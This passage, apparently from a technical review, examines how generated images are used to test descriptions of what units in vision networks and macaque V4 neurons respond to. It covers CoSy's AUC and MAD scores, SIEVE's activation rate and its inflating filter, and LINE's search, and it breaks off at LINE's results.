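One objection was that the researchers had used only ResNet50, so the optimised images might reflect that network and its training photographs instead of the neurons. Both reviewers thought the claim that V4 neurons form groups resembling units in artificial networks might be circular, because the images that define the groups came from such a network. One of them asked whether ResNet was "just re-stating what it already knows". Only 55 of more than 1,200 recorded neurons contributed to the test in the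 living animal, and the average correlation on ordinary photographs was 0.43, which left much room for improvement.

The test in the monkey answers part of this. Whatever ResNet50 contributed to the images, the test measured the responses of real neurons, and the second reviewer counted this direct check as a key strength. But it shows only that the images drive the neurons. Ponce and colleagues got similar but not identical images when they repeated a search on the same neuron, and Ding and colleagues found sets of quite different images that drew strong responses. If many images drive a neuron well, the network used for the search may influence which one is found, and therefore which feature a researcher concludes the neuron prefers. The same applies to the photographs used to form a semantic hypothesis, because a twin chose them.

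Later work with the same recordings partly answers the objection about ResNet50. In *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023) trained a different network from scratch on the V4 responses, rather than starting with one trained to classify photographs. Images optimised through the new network usually showed the same feature as the ResNet50 images, although most were smaller. The new network also predicted the monkey's recorded responses to the ResNet50 images better than the ResNet50 model had. The preferred features are therefore probably not just a product of ResNet50, although their exact size and appearance depend on the model.

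### Diffusion models as a source of natural-looking images

Gradient ascent can produce images that look like nothing in the world and that exploit quirks of a particular model. Pierzchlewicz and colleagues tried to prevent this by making the images with a diffusion model trained on ImageNet. At every step of removing noise, their method estimates what the finished picture will look like, passes that estimate to the model of the neuron, and nudges the picture in the direction that raises the predicted response:

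guided step = ordinary denoising step + λ × direction that raises the response

Raising λ increases the predicted response but makes the pictures look less natural. The model of the neuron guides image generation in place of the text prompt used in Imagen.

The researchers compared diffusion with gradient ascent on 90 V4 neurons. They made images with one network and predicted the responses with another, to test whether the images would still work outside the model that produced them. The average predicted response was higher for the diffusion images than for the gradient ascent images, by 19 per cent when the ResNet50 model was used to make them and by 24 per cent when the newer network was used. Each diffusion image took 46 seconds to make, compared with 219 for gradient ascent, which would help in experiments that have to fit into one day.

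All of these gains are predictions. The study included no new recordings of monkeys viewing the diffusion images, so it does not show that the diffusion model improved measured responses.

In the same results, a second copy of the ResNet50 model predicted an average response of 11.76 to diffusion images made with its own kind of network, but only 5.50 to those made with the newer network. The predicted response to a natural-looking picture can therefore still depend heavily on which model guided it. Pictures made from text are less exposed to this problem because Imagen never receives any signal from the twin. The twin's errors can enter only through the choice of the 15 photographs and the affine search, and both leave far less room to exploit those errors than hundreds of small adjustments to the image.

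*Brain Diffusion for Visual Exploration* (2023) applied a similar method to human brain scans, to generate images meant to activate a whole region, such as one that responds to faces. The researchers had people judge what the images contained, and left it to future scanning experiments to test whether the images maximise activity in their target regions. They have since shown such images to volunteers in a scanner, though scans provide little information about single neurons.

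### Realistic pictures and live neurons

Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, come closer to testing neurons with pictures made from text. They used the live firing of macaque neurons to evolve images with two generators side by side. DeePSim, the kind of generator Ponce and colleagues used in their earlier experiments, produces painterly textures and shapes. BigGAN produces realistic photographs of objects and cannot easily make a picture without an object. The monkeys saw pictures from both generators in random order, so any drift in the recording affected the two equally.

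A run counted as successful if the firing rate rose significantly above its starting level:

| Area | Successful runs with textures (DeePSim) | Successful runs with realistic objects (BigGAN) |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

These counts understate how strongly realistic pictures can make neurons fire, because success is measured relative to the starting point. BigGAN's unoptimised realistic pictures tended to produce more firing than DeePSim's textures in every area, which left less room to improve. But in V1 and V4, DeePSim's textures were producing more firing than BigGAN's pictures within a few rounds. Even among the V4 runs in which both generators succeeded, the final response to BigGAN's pictures was about 13 per cent lower.

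The V1 result is a reason for caution about the high pass rates that Lad and colleagues predicted for V1. That result comes from only ten runs, and Imagen is more flexible than BigGAN because users can prompt it for plain stripes. But a V1 neuron responds to only a small part of an image, and a generator trained to produce whole scenes may give poor control over the exact width and position of an edge within that part.

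The experiment is more encouraging for V4, where realistic pictures could make many neurons fire strongly. The two generators often produced quite different pictures that shared a detail in the same place. For one neuron in the inferotemporal cortex, DeePSim produced a brown curved surface and BigGAN produced a bird on grass with a similar curve along its neck. The two pictures made the neuron fire about equally. Across neurons, the important regions of the two pictures overlapped only modestly, with a median correlation of 0.13, but significantly more than for pictures from different neurons.

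This supports Lad and colleagues' instruction to Gemini to describe features instead of naming objects, because an image generated from a prompt for a bird would drive such a neuron only if the bird's neck happened to curve the right way in the right place. But the search in Wang and Ponce's experiment found the right bird by trying hundreds of pictures and measuring the firing after each one, while Imagen had 15 attempts per neuron and no feedback.

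## CoSy: scoring descriptions with generated and control images

Kopf and colleagues turned the test with generated images into a standard score for descriptions of artificial units. Their method, CoSy (Concept Synthesis), measures how much more strongly a unit responds to images generated from its description than to ordinary photographs.

Before CoSy, teams that wrote software for describing units usually graded the results in their own way, so the grades could not be compared across methods. Some checked descriptions against class names, which works only for the output units of a classifier. One team paid crowd workers to pick the best description, and another compared its descriptions with ones written by people. CoSy needs only a description and a unit's activations, and researchers still use it to evaluate new methods, including *LINE* and the method introduced in *Contrastive Semantic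 Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026). Some of the CoSy researchers adapted it to language models in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), comparing a unit's activations on ten generated passages with its activations on random passages.

### The three steps

The first step is to generate images from the description. Kopf and colleagues added the description to the end of a fixed phrase, "realistic photo of a close up of". They gave this prompt to Stable Diffusion XL, an open text-to-image model, and generated 50 images.

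The second step is to record the unit's activation on each generated image and on a set of control images. The controls are photographs from the validation set of the dataset used to train the network. For ImageNet, there are 50,000 photographs, 50 from each of 1,000 classes. They are chosen without regard to the description, so a few will usually show what it describes.

The third step is to compare the two sets of activations, for which Kopf and colleagues use two scores. The first is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, a standard measure of how well a number separates two groups. It can be calculated by pairing every generated image with every control image:

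AUC = pairs in which the generated image has the higher activation ÷ all pairs

The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen generated image activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image. An AUC of 1 means that every generated image activates the unit more than every control image does. An irrelevant description should score 0.5 on average.

The second score is the mean activation difference, or MAD:

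MAD = (mean activation on generated images − mean activation on controls) ÷ standard deviation of activations on controls

Suppose a unit's activations are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 on five control images and 2.5, 4, 4.5 and 5 on four generated ones. The activation of 2.5 is higher than three of the control activations, and the other three generated activations are higher than all five. The generated image therefore has the higher activation in 18 of the 20 pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.90. The mean activation is 4 on the generated images and 2 on the controls, and the standard deviation on the controls is 1, so the MAD is 2.

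If the strongest generated image had an activation of 25 instead of 5, the MAD would rise from 2 to 7, but the AUC would stay at 0.90. If one of the controls at 3 were at 13 instead, the MAD would fall from 2 to 0, because the two means would be equal, while the AUC would fall only to 0.75. The MAD reflects how large the responses are, which makes it sensitive to a few extreme ones.

The AUC is also the average response percentile of the generated images among the controls, divided by 100, so an AUC of 0.95 corresponds to an average at the 95th percentile. Every generated image counts towards the AUC, whereas with the pass rates of Lad and colleagues, it is unclear whether a unit passed based on its best image.

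A description can have a high AUC even if its generated images activate the unit only fairly modestly. Bouanani and colleagues calculated the AUC in nearly the same way, with 500 random photographs as controls. They also divided the mean activation on the generated images by the unit's highest activation on any photograph in a large set. For 200 units in ResNet50, the best version of their method produced descriptions with an average AUC of 0.92, but the images generated from those descriptions reached, on average, only 41 per cent of the unit's highest activation.

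### Checking the scores against known labels

A score for descriptions should be high for a correct description and low for a wrong one. Kopf and colleagues tested whether CoSy meets this requirement on 50 output units from each of four image classifiers, scoring each unit's true class name and a randomly chosen class name.

| Network | AUC, true label | AUC, random label | MAD, true label | MAD, random label |
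|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The averages are about as far apart as they could be. But the AUCs for random labels varied widely between units, with a standard deviation of about 0.22. If they follow a bell curve, roughly one random label in 15 would score above 0.8. This is unsurprising, since an output unit for beagles probably responds to other dogs too. But it makes an AUC of 0.8 for a single unit weak evidence that its description is right.

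It is also an easy test, because the networks were trained to make each of these units respond to its class, and most random labels are far from the correct one. It would be harder to tell "coffee mug" from "cup", or a correct description from one that is slightly too narrow. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that both of CoSy's scores often fail to penalise descriptions that are too narrow.

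Kopf and colleagues repeated the check after removing the photographs of the true class from the controls. The AUCs for true labels did not change, but the MADs rose. In ViT-B/16, removing 50 of the 50,000 photographs raised the MAD by 12 per cent, from 13.12 to 14.7. Those few photographs activate the unit so strongly that they noticeably widen the spread of the controls, which is the denominator of the MAD.

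### Generated and natural images of the same class

In all four networks, the output unit for the median class responded slightly more strongly to generated pictures of its class than to photographs of it. The researchers compared 50 generated pictures with 50 photographs for every class, such as "coffee mug".

Kopf and colleagues consider the difference small because zero lies within one standard deviation of it. This standard is lenient because the standard deviation measures how much the difference varies between classes, and a much smaller shift could still be real. Generated images may well activate these units more because they show, for example, a typical mug close up and in good light, while a photograph might show half a mug on a crowded desk.

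The random labels had an average AUC slightly below 0.5, even though their images came from the same generator. This is good evidence that output units do not respond to images just because they are generated.

Units in earlier layers could behave differently. If one of them responds to blurred backgrounds, for example, then close-up pictures of almost anything might give it a high AUC, because close-ups often have blurred backgrounds and many of the control photographs do not. Generated controls would remove this advantage. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) used a score of this kind, based on CoSy, with pictures generated for every label in the vocabulary:

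score = (mean activation for the chosen label − lowest mean for any label) ÷ (highest mean for any label − lowest mean for any label)

A label scores 1 only if its pictures activate the unit more, on average, than the pictures for any other label. The drawback is that this requires generating pictures for the whole vocabulary.

### The prompt and the generator

Kopf and colleagues chose their prompt and image model by checking how closely the generated pictures resembled photographs. They tried five prompts with two models, Stable Diffusion XL and Stable Cascade, on 50 ImageNet classes. They measured similarity with CLIP, a model that turns images and text into comparable embeddings.

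The close-up prompt with Stable Diffusion XL had the highest similarity, 0.72, but "a" followed by the class name reached 0.70. Only "a painting of" was clearly worse, at 0.64. For Places365, a collection of scene photographs, "photo of" did slightly better than the close-up prompt, perhaps because a close-up of a kitchen or a valley leaves out most of what identifies it. CoSy therefore uses "photo of" for networks trained on Places365.

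The choice involves a trade-off with variety. With Stable Diffusion XL, pictures of the same ImageNet class had an average similarity of 0.89 for the close-up prompt and 0.84 for "photo of". Stable Cascade's pictures were more alike, at 0.92 or above for every prompt. If all 50 pictures show nearly the same mug from nearly the same angle, they test the description little better than a handful would.

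This may affect broad descriptions most. The researchers generated pictures for "ladybug" and "pug" and for increasingly general terms above them, up to "entity". The pictures for general terms were not noticeably more varied than those for specific ones. This small experiment, with only two starting points, suggests that 50 pictures of "an animal" may cover only a small part of the animal kingdom. A unit that responds only to those animals would then appear to match the broad description.

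These comparisons concern how the pictures look, so they do not show how much a description's AUC or MAD would change with another prompt or generator. *LINE* provides some evidence that the generator matters, since it scored slightly lower on CoSy when it used a different image model from CoSy's to search for descriptions.

Kopf and colleagues tested the effect of the random starting noise by generating pictures of six classes with ten seeds each. The average AUC was 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.0007 between seeds. But scores this close to 1 have almost no room to vary. Seeds might matter more for a description with an AUC of 0.8, where some pictures activate the unit and others don't. The released code makes results hard to reproduce exactly. *LINE* reports that the code skips pictures it has already made and does not reset the seed between descriptions, so scoring the same descriptions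 in a different order can change the results.

### Comparing three description methods

With the score in place, Kopf and colleagues compared three methods for describing units:

- MILAN writes free-form descriptions. Its captioning model learned from descriptions that people had written of image regions, and the method favours phrases that fit a unit's most activating regions better than they would fit any other unit's.
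- CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to choose the best match from a list of words, in this case the 20,000 most common English words plus the class names of the dataset.
- INVERT chooses from the labels of a labelled image collection. It picks the label whose photographs the unit best separates from the rest, as measured by AUC.

They ran all three on 50 randomly chosen units from a late layer in each of six networks. These units have no known correct description. The table gives the average AUC, with the average MAD in brackets.

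| Network and training images | MILAN | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, ImageNet | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.93 (3.85) | 0.93 (3.23) |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | 0.44 (−0.08) | 0.95 (4.98) | 0.96 (4.62) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.53 (0.12) | 0.78 (1.29) | 0.89 (1.67) |
| DINO ViT-S/8, ImageNet | 0.59 (0.37) | 0.95 (4.59) | 0.73 (2.70) |
| DenseNet161, Places365 | 0.56 (0.44) | 0.82 (2.52) | 0.85 (2.21) |
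| ResNet50, Places365 | 0.65 (1.11) | 0.92 (3.73) | 0.94 (3.54) |

MILAN did little better than random labels had done on the output units. Of the other two methods, INVERT had the higher AUC in four of the six networks, while CLIP-Dissect had the higher MAD in five. Kopf and colleagues point out that INVERT chooses its labels by AUC, which probably gives it an advantage on that score. Several of the gaps are also too small to mean much. With 50 units and standard deviations of 0.06 to 0.08, the difference between 0.95 and 0.96 in ResNet50 could easily be due to chance.

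Scores also depend on the vocabulary. *LINE* concluded that adding the dataset's class names had raised the scores of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, so it ran both methods with their original vocabularies. For ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, this gave an average AUC of 0.87 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.88 for INVERT. *LINE* also used a different sample of units, so the vocabulary may not account for the whole drop. But class names are likely to do well on CoSy, because late units in a classifier tend to respond to things that help separate the classes, and image models are good at drawing common objects.

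### Lower layers

Kopf and colleagues also compared the layers of ResNet18, scoring 50 units in each of the four main blocks and in the output layer. They added a fourth method, FALCON, which matches captions to cropped parts of a unit's most activating images and discards captions that also fit weakly activating images. Scores were generally lower in earlier layers for all the methods, although AUC declined less than MAD. MILAN and FALCON stayed near an AUC of 0.5.

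FALCON normally describes only units that pass certain thresholds, which left 7 units in the second block, 5 in the third and 15 in the fourth. The researchers removed the thresholds to get a random sample, which could have hurt FALCON's scores. When they repeated the comparison on only the units FALCON accepts, it still scored lower than INVERT and CLIP-Dissect.

Poor descriptions probably explain part of the decline. Units in early layers respond to simple things such as edges, colours and textures, but in the examples Kopf and colleagues looked at from the second block, the methods mostly gave more complicated descriptions. INVERT could hardly give simpler ones, because its vocabulary consists of object names.

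But even a perfect description of an early unit may get a low MAD, because simple features are common in the control photographs. Suppose a unit has about the same high activation whenever a feature is present and almost none otherwise. If a share p of the controls contain the feature, and every generated image does, then:

highest possible MAD ≈ √((1 − p) ÷ p)

highest possible AUC ≈ 1 − p ÷ 2

The second formula holds because a generated image activates the unit more strongly than nearly all the controls without the feature and about half of those with it. For a feature found in one photograph in a thousand, the limits are about 32 for the MAD and almost 1 for the AUC. For a feature found in a tenth of photographs, they are 3 and 0.95. Real activations are graded, so these limits are rough guides, but they fit the pattern in ResNet18, where MAD fell more than AUC. They are also a reason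 not to rank units from different layers by their MAD.

### When the image model cannot draw the description

MILAN's descriptions included "white areas", "similar patterns" and "nothing". Kopf and colleagues think their image model's difficulty with such phrases contributed a lot to MILAN's low scores. CoSy's main weakness is that a low score alone cannot show whether the description was wrong or the generated images failed to match it.

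"White areas" could be a correct description, since some units may respond to any large pale patch, whether it is snow, a wall or an overcast sky. But it is unclear what a close-up photo of white areas should look like, and an image model may produce a white object with strong shadows, or a textured surface with hardly any plain white. If the unit doesn't respond to such images, we learn very little about the description. White areas are also common in photographs, so many of the controls would activate the unit too, which would lower the AUC even if the generated images were good. If 40 per cent of the controls had pale patches as large as those in the generated images, the highest possible AUC would be about 0.80.

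Kopf and colleagues defend the score by arguing that when an image model has trouble with an abstract phrase, the description is partly at fault, since people should be able to understand it. This is convincing for "nothing" and "similar patterns", which would give a person no better idea than an image model of what the unit responds to. It is less convincing for "white areas", which anyone could find in a photograph, or for a line at a particular angle. Such a line is easy to understand and to draw with a ruler, but Lad and colleagues could not get one from a far newer image model.

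The check with known labels shows that a low score is strong evidence against a description such as "coffee mug". It doesn't show this for a phrase like "white areas", because it used only class names, most of which are objects that image models draw well. For such a phrase, someone would first have to look at the pictures, or ask a separate vision model, to check that they match the description. If they don't, the low score should not count against the description. A more direct solution for simple features is to find or draw suitable images by hand. If photographs dominated by white areas activate the unit strongly and the generated pictures do not, the low score is due to the image model.

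Kopf and colleagues suggest that more specialised image models could reduce the problem, and they hope to apply CoSy to medical images. Some fields don't have a suitable model yet. Bouanani and colleagues, who described units in a network trained on images of skin lesions, had no generator for such images, so they could not calculate the AUC. Instead, they used real images and measured how well each unit's activations correlated with a second model's estimate of how closely each image matched the description.

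## SIEVE: counting the generated images that reach the top one per cent

CoSy scores a finished description. Generated images can also help earlier, in choosing which of several candidate labels for a unit to keep. *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (Bai, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) used them to pick the best of five labels. A later method, SIEVE, uses them to reject labels altogether.

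### Choosing among five labels

Describe-and-Dissect, the method of Bai and colleagues, starts much like the procedure for monkey neurons. One model captions the photographs that most activate a unit, along with crops of their most activating regions. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a language model, then condenses the captions into five candidate labels of a few words each. Stable Diffusion makes ten images from each label, and the researchers run all 50 through the network and rank them by activation, with the strongest ranked 1.

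Each label's score depends on its five best-ranked images. The researchers square the five ranks and average them, so a low result is good. If one label's best images rank 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, the average is 22. If another's rank 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10, it is 55. The label with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0. The final score is:

score = points × average similarity between the label's images and the unit's most activating photographs

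The CLIP similarity term doesn't fit the purpose of the test well, because it gives higher values to images that reproduce incidental features of the photographs, such as a grassy background, whether or not the unit responds to them. The effect is probably limited, since the second-placed label can overtake the first only if its similarity is more than a third higher.

The selection step improved the labels slightly. For 200 units in ResNet50, people rated how well each label described ten of the unit's most activating photographs, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 3.84 when the researchers took the first candidate and 3.97 when they used generated images to choose among the candidates. Labels for the earliest of the four layers did not improve.

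These ratings may miss the main benefit, because the raters saw only the top photographs and could not tell when a label included an irrelevant background.

Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, similarly criticise such studies for ignoring a unit's weaker activations. They asked crowd workers to mark which images showed the labelled concept, then estimated the correlation between the concept's presence and the unit's activation across the whole image collection. The average correlation over two networks was 0.120 for Describe-and-Dissect and 0.160 for CLIP-Dissect. In the study by Bai and colleagues, raters had picked Describe-and-Dissect's labels as the best for ResNet50 more than twice as often as CLIP-Dissect's. Oikarinen and colleagues replaced GPT-3.5 with a newer language model, so the systems were not identical, but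 the reversal suggests that labels can fit the photographs that activate a unit most strongly while describing the rest of its behaviour poorly.

Describe-and-Dissect also always returns a label. If all five candidates are wrong, it picks the least bad one.

### From top images to concepts

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) designed SIEVE to leave some units without a label. They argue that networks contain redundant units with no clear function, and that describing these units misleads people about how the network makes decisions. They mostly examine the layer just before a classifier's output.

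SIEVE first checks how sharply a unit distinguishes between natural images. It keeps the unit only if:

99th-percentile activation ÷ median activation > 10

A unit with a median of 0.05 and a 99th percentile of 0.8 has a ratio of 16 and stays, while one with a median of 0.3 and a 99th percentile of 1.5 has a ratio of 5 and drops out. This requirement is so strict that most V4 neurons with graded responses would probably fail it. Even an exponential distribution, whose skewness of 2 marked the boundary for sparse neurons in the macaque studies, has a ratio of only about 6.6.

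For each remaining unit, SIEVE takes the 20 most activating images, crops them to the region where the activation is highest, and groups the crops by appearance. It repeatedly merges the most similar groups, and chooses how many to keep by measuring how compact and well separated they are. CLIP then compares each group's crops with a fixed list of phrases, and the two phrases with the highest average similarity become that group's concepts.

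Grouping is a sensible precaution against merging several features into one description, as may have happened with the hypotheses about suppression in V1. The fixed list is more restrictive, because SIEVE cannot propose a concept that is missing from it.

### The activation rate

The last step is to generate images from each concept, using different starting noise for each image, and count how many activate the unit strongly:

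activation rate = generated images with an activation above T ÷ all images generated from the concept

T is the 99th percentile of the unit's activations on natural images, so random photographs would have an activation rate of about 1 per cent.

Ji and colleagues illustrate the measure with unit 162 in the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-18 network. The unit's top images suggested two concepts, "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 0.26 for beards and 0.98 for the coat. These rates would correspond to 13 and 49 images out of 50, although they don't report how many images they generated.

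The researchers conclude that the beard concept may be wrong. It is clearly the worse of the two, but 0.26 is still about 26 times the rate for random photographs, so something in the beard pictures, possibly curly hair, activates the unit. The image model may also have drawn bearded men when the original crops showed dogs' muzzles, in which case the low rate would partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

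The activation rate is a much stricter test than best-of-n selection. If only the best of 15 images counted, as the caption to Lad and colleagues' results table says, the beard concept would pass about 99 per cent of the time. But like CoSy's scores, the rate can fail to penalise a label that is too narrow, such as "beagle" for a unit that responds to all dogs.

### Results on ResNet50

Ji and colleagues compared SIEVE with six other methods on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet. Three of these, CLIP-Dissect, Network Dissection and WWW, choose their labels from a fixed list. Oikarinen and Weng introduced the first in *CLIP-Dissect* (2022) as a fast way to label units without annotated images.

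| Method | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| SIEVE | 86.29% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.91% |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.46% |
| WWW | 50.23% |
| FALCON | 46.32% |
| MILAN | 46.10% |
| Network Dissection | 45.01% |

SIEVE's rate is about 1.5 times that of CLIP-Dissect, as Ji and colleagues state in their abstract. The gap was similar on a ResNet-18 trained on the scene photographs of Places365, with 84.40 per cent for SIEVE and 56.90 per cent for CLIP-Dissect.

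SIEVE's advantage almost disappears where the right answer is known. For the output units of ResNet50, the researchers used CLIP's text embeddings to measure how close each label was in meaning to the true class name. SIEVE averaged 0.791 and CLIP-Dissect 0.787 with the same list of common words. With a smaller list, CLIP-Dissect was slightly ahead, at 0.794 against 0.785. Output units may be too easy to label for this test to show a difference between the methods. But SIEVE is far ahead only on its own measure, which is a reason to look more closely at how that measure works.

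### How the filter raises the average

SIEVE calculates the mean activation rate over all its concepts, discards every concept below that mean, and recalculates the mean over the rest. The 86.29 per cent is the second mean.

This procedure raises the average even if no concept improves. Suppose five concepts have rates of 20, 60, 80, 95 and 95 per cent, with a mean of 70. Discarding the two below 70 leaves 80, 95 and 95, and the mean rises to 90. The new mean fairly describes the surviving concepts, but a reader also needs to know how many were discarded. The paper gives no count of the concepts or units that remained.

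The cut-off is relative, too. A concept with a rate of 65 per cent would fail in the example above but would pass in a set with a mean of 45 per cent. A fixed cut-off, such as 50 per cent, would make it easier to compare networks and methods.

Another problem arises if the same images determine both which concepts survive and the final mean. The filter favours concepts whose measured rates are high by chance, which inflates the mean. Suppose every concept had a true rate of 70 per cent and SIEVE made 20 images for each. Discarding the concepts with measured rates below 70 per cent would raise the mean to about 78 per cent, but a new set of images for the remaining concepts would bring it back to about 70.

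Neuroscientists call this mistake double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009) warns that using one dataset both to select results and to analyse them distorts the statistics. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019) include it in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, a list for reviewers. The usual remedy is to analyse fresh data, which is easy to get here because an image model can generate as many new images as needed. Ji and colleagues do not report using fresh images after the filter.

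They did measure SIEVE's rate with parts of the method removed:

| Version of SIEVE | Mean activation rate |
|---|---|
| Complete | 86.29% |
| Without grouping | 81.52% |
| Without the check on how selective units are | 77.90% |
| Without verification | 72.87% |
| Without any of the three | 45.57% |

Verification, which includes the filter, therefore adds 13.4 percentage points to a version that already has the other two steps. Some of that gain seems to be real, because on the output units verification also raised the similarity to the true class names from 0.766 to 0.791, and the filter does not use those names. Even this comparison could overstate the improvement if the researchers scored only the concepts that survived, since the discarded ones may have belonged to the units that are hardest to label.

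### Whether the other methods had the same filter

The paper does not state whether the other six methods went through the filter. It introduces the filter while defining the mean activation rate, so the filter may have applied to every method. But the 72.87 per cent for SIEVE without verification appears to be an average over unfiltered concepts. The simplest reading is that the other methods, which also have no verification step, were unfiltered too.

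MILAN's result is hard to reconcile with that reading. Kopf and colleagues found an average AUC of 0.44 for MILAN's descriptions of late units in ResNet50, slightly worse than chance. If 46 per cent of its generated images reached the top one per cent and the rest activated the units no more than ordinary images did, the AUC would be about 0.73. A filter that removed MILAN's worst descriptions would help explain the difference, but so might different units, prompts or image models. The published figures are not enough to determine the cause.

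If the other methods were unfiltered, the fairest comparison available is between SIEVE without verification, at 72.87 per cent, and CLIP-Dissect, at 57.91 per cent. The gap is then 15 points instead of 28. Even this comparison may favour SIEVE, because SIEVE leaves out units that respond too evenly, and the paper does not say whether the other methods had to label them.

Filtering CLIP-Dissect's labels in the same way would be another fair test. The outcome depends on how widely its rates vary. If they were spread evenly between 16 and 100 per cent, the mean would be 58, and discarding the labels below that would raise it to 79. SIEVE would then lead by only about seven points. The test would be easy to run, because nothing in the filter is specific to SIEVE, and it would show how much of the lead comes from finding better concepts.

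### The test on satellite images

Generated images are a less natural test for a network trained on unusual pictures. Ji and colleagues tested this on a ResNet-18 trained on EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images labelled by land cover, such as forest or river.

| Method | Network trained on ordinary scenes | Network trained on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| SIEVE | 84.40% | 75.45% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 56.90% | 43.16% |
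| WWW | 46.79% | 37.43% |

All three rates fell. The researchers attribute this to differences in perspective and texture between the aerial views and the generated pictures. They also see SIEVE's result as a sign that verification still helps under these conditions. That may be right, but the filter's cut-off falls with the initial mean, so a concept too weak to pass the filter in the scene network could pass it in the satellite network.

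Three quarters of the pictures still reached the top one per cent, which is surprising because they looked so little like satellite images. This may be because unfamiliar pictures activate some of these units strongly, whatever they show. If the threshold came from satellite images alone, it would not rule this out, since an ordinary street scene might exceed it because of colours or edges that rarely appear from above.

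A finding by Bai and colleagues makes this plausible. They applied Describe-and-Dissect to a ResNet50 trained on EuroSAT, taking the top images from a mixture of satellite images and ordinary photographs. The most common label in the last block was "fishing", given to 853 of the 2,048 units (41.65 per cent). Satellite images of land cover don't show people fishing, so the label presumably came from the ordinary photographs. When the researchers removed all the "fishing" units, the network's accuracy stayed at 95.26 per cent.

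Bai and colleagues argue that a description should hold for every input, including generated images unlike the training data. A unit labelled "car" should respond to all kinds of cars; otherwise it needs a narrower label. This standard is reasonable if the aim is to describe the unit completely, but someone who uses the network only on satellite images has less reason to care how a unit responds to a photograph of a fishing trip.

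Ji and colleagues could test whether units respond to unfamiliar pictures in general by measuring activation rates for randomly chosen concepts. If pictures of coffee mugs also pushed many of the satellite network's units above the threshold, the 75.45 per cent would be weak evidence for the concepts SIEVE chose.

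## LINE: searching for the description whose images drive a unit hardest

SIEVE generates images only for concepts it has already chosen, so it can reject a poor concept but cannot use the result to find a better one. *LINE*, by Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), uses the results to guide its search. A language model proposes a new concept based on the scores of those tried so far, and a text-to-image model generates images of it. The unit's average activation on those images becomes the concept's score.

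The method needs only one number per image from the unit, so researchers could also run it on the digital twin of a monkey neuron. However, a search for the highest predicted response would also favour concepts for which the twin overestimates the neuron's response.

### How the search works

LINE first runs 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network and averages the unit's activations for each class. It puts the names of the five classes with the highest averages on a scoreboard, along with five picked at random to add variety.

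Each round then has four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small language model, reads the scoreboard and proposes a concept of one to three words.
2. Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), the image model that CoSy also uses, draws five pictures of the concept, with randomly chosen camera angles and lighting.
3. The network processes the pictures, and LINE records the unit's activation on each.
4. The mean of the five activations becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.

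The instructions to Llama include worked examples. In one of them, the best concepts are a soccer ball, a ladybug, dice and a dalmatian, and the right proposal is "polka dots".

The scoreboard always holds ten concepts. A new concept that beats the lowest score replaces that entry. A weaker one still gets a place, and LINE removes an older concept at random, with

probability of removal ∝ highest score on the board − the concept's own score

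The best concept therefore never drops out. After ten rounds, Llama writes a summary concept based on the top three, and LINE scores this concept in the same way. The final label is the concept with the highest score, even if it was there from the start.

Zaigrajew and colleagues score concepts by mean activation because many concepts reach an AUC near 1, so AUC barely separates them. They also rejected MAD, the difference in mean activation between generated and control images, because it depends on the choice of control images. For a single unit, however, MAD only subtracts one fixed number from the mean and divides the result by another, so both measures rank the concepts in the same order whichever control images are used. In effect, LINE searches for the label with the highest MAD, one of the two scores that CoSy later uses to judge the label.

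### From "pool table" to "weightlifting"

The paper shows the whole search for unit 1255, which is in a late layer of a ResNet50 trained on the scene photographs of Places365. The highest-scoring starting labels were "pool table" (0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62), and the lowest was "chocolate sauce" (0.06).

| Round | Proposed concept | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parallel bars | 0.35 |
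| 2 | flat surface | 0.11 |
| 3 | weightlifting | 1.46 |
| 4 | bar | 0.10 |
| 5 | weighted axis | 0.16 |
| 6 | iron | 0.23 |
| 7 | heavy bar | 0.18 |
| 8 | dumbbell | 0.72 |
| 9 | barbell | 0.62 |
| 10 | weight bar | 0.64 |
| Summary | table-based exercise | 0.66 |

In round 2, Llama linked the pool table and the gym equipment by their flat surfaces, but this failed. In round 3, it focused on the use of weights and generated "weightlifting", which scored far above everything else. Pictures of weightlifting usually contain a person, a room and equipment, and any of these might explain the high score.

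The remaining rounds achieved little. Three of the ten proposals were already on the starting scoreboard, probably because the list of forbidden concepts contains only Llama's own earlier proposals. The others were mostly variations on a heavy bar.

The search also left the pool table unexplained, though it still had the second-highest score at the end. Llama didn't try a label such as "recreation room", which might have covered both activities. The researchers say that "table-based exercise" captures the broader meaning of what the unit has learned. That claim seems generous, since pictures of table-based exercise activated the unit less than pictures of a plain pool table.

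### Results on CoSy

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran LINE on units from six networks and scored the labels with CoSy. They also used a correlation score that involves no generated images. It compares a unit's activations on real photographs with a second model's estimate of how well the label fits each photograph. The table gives averages over the six networks.

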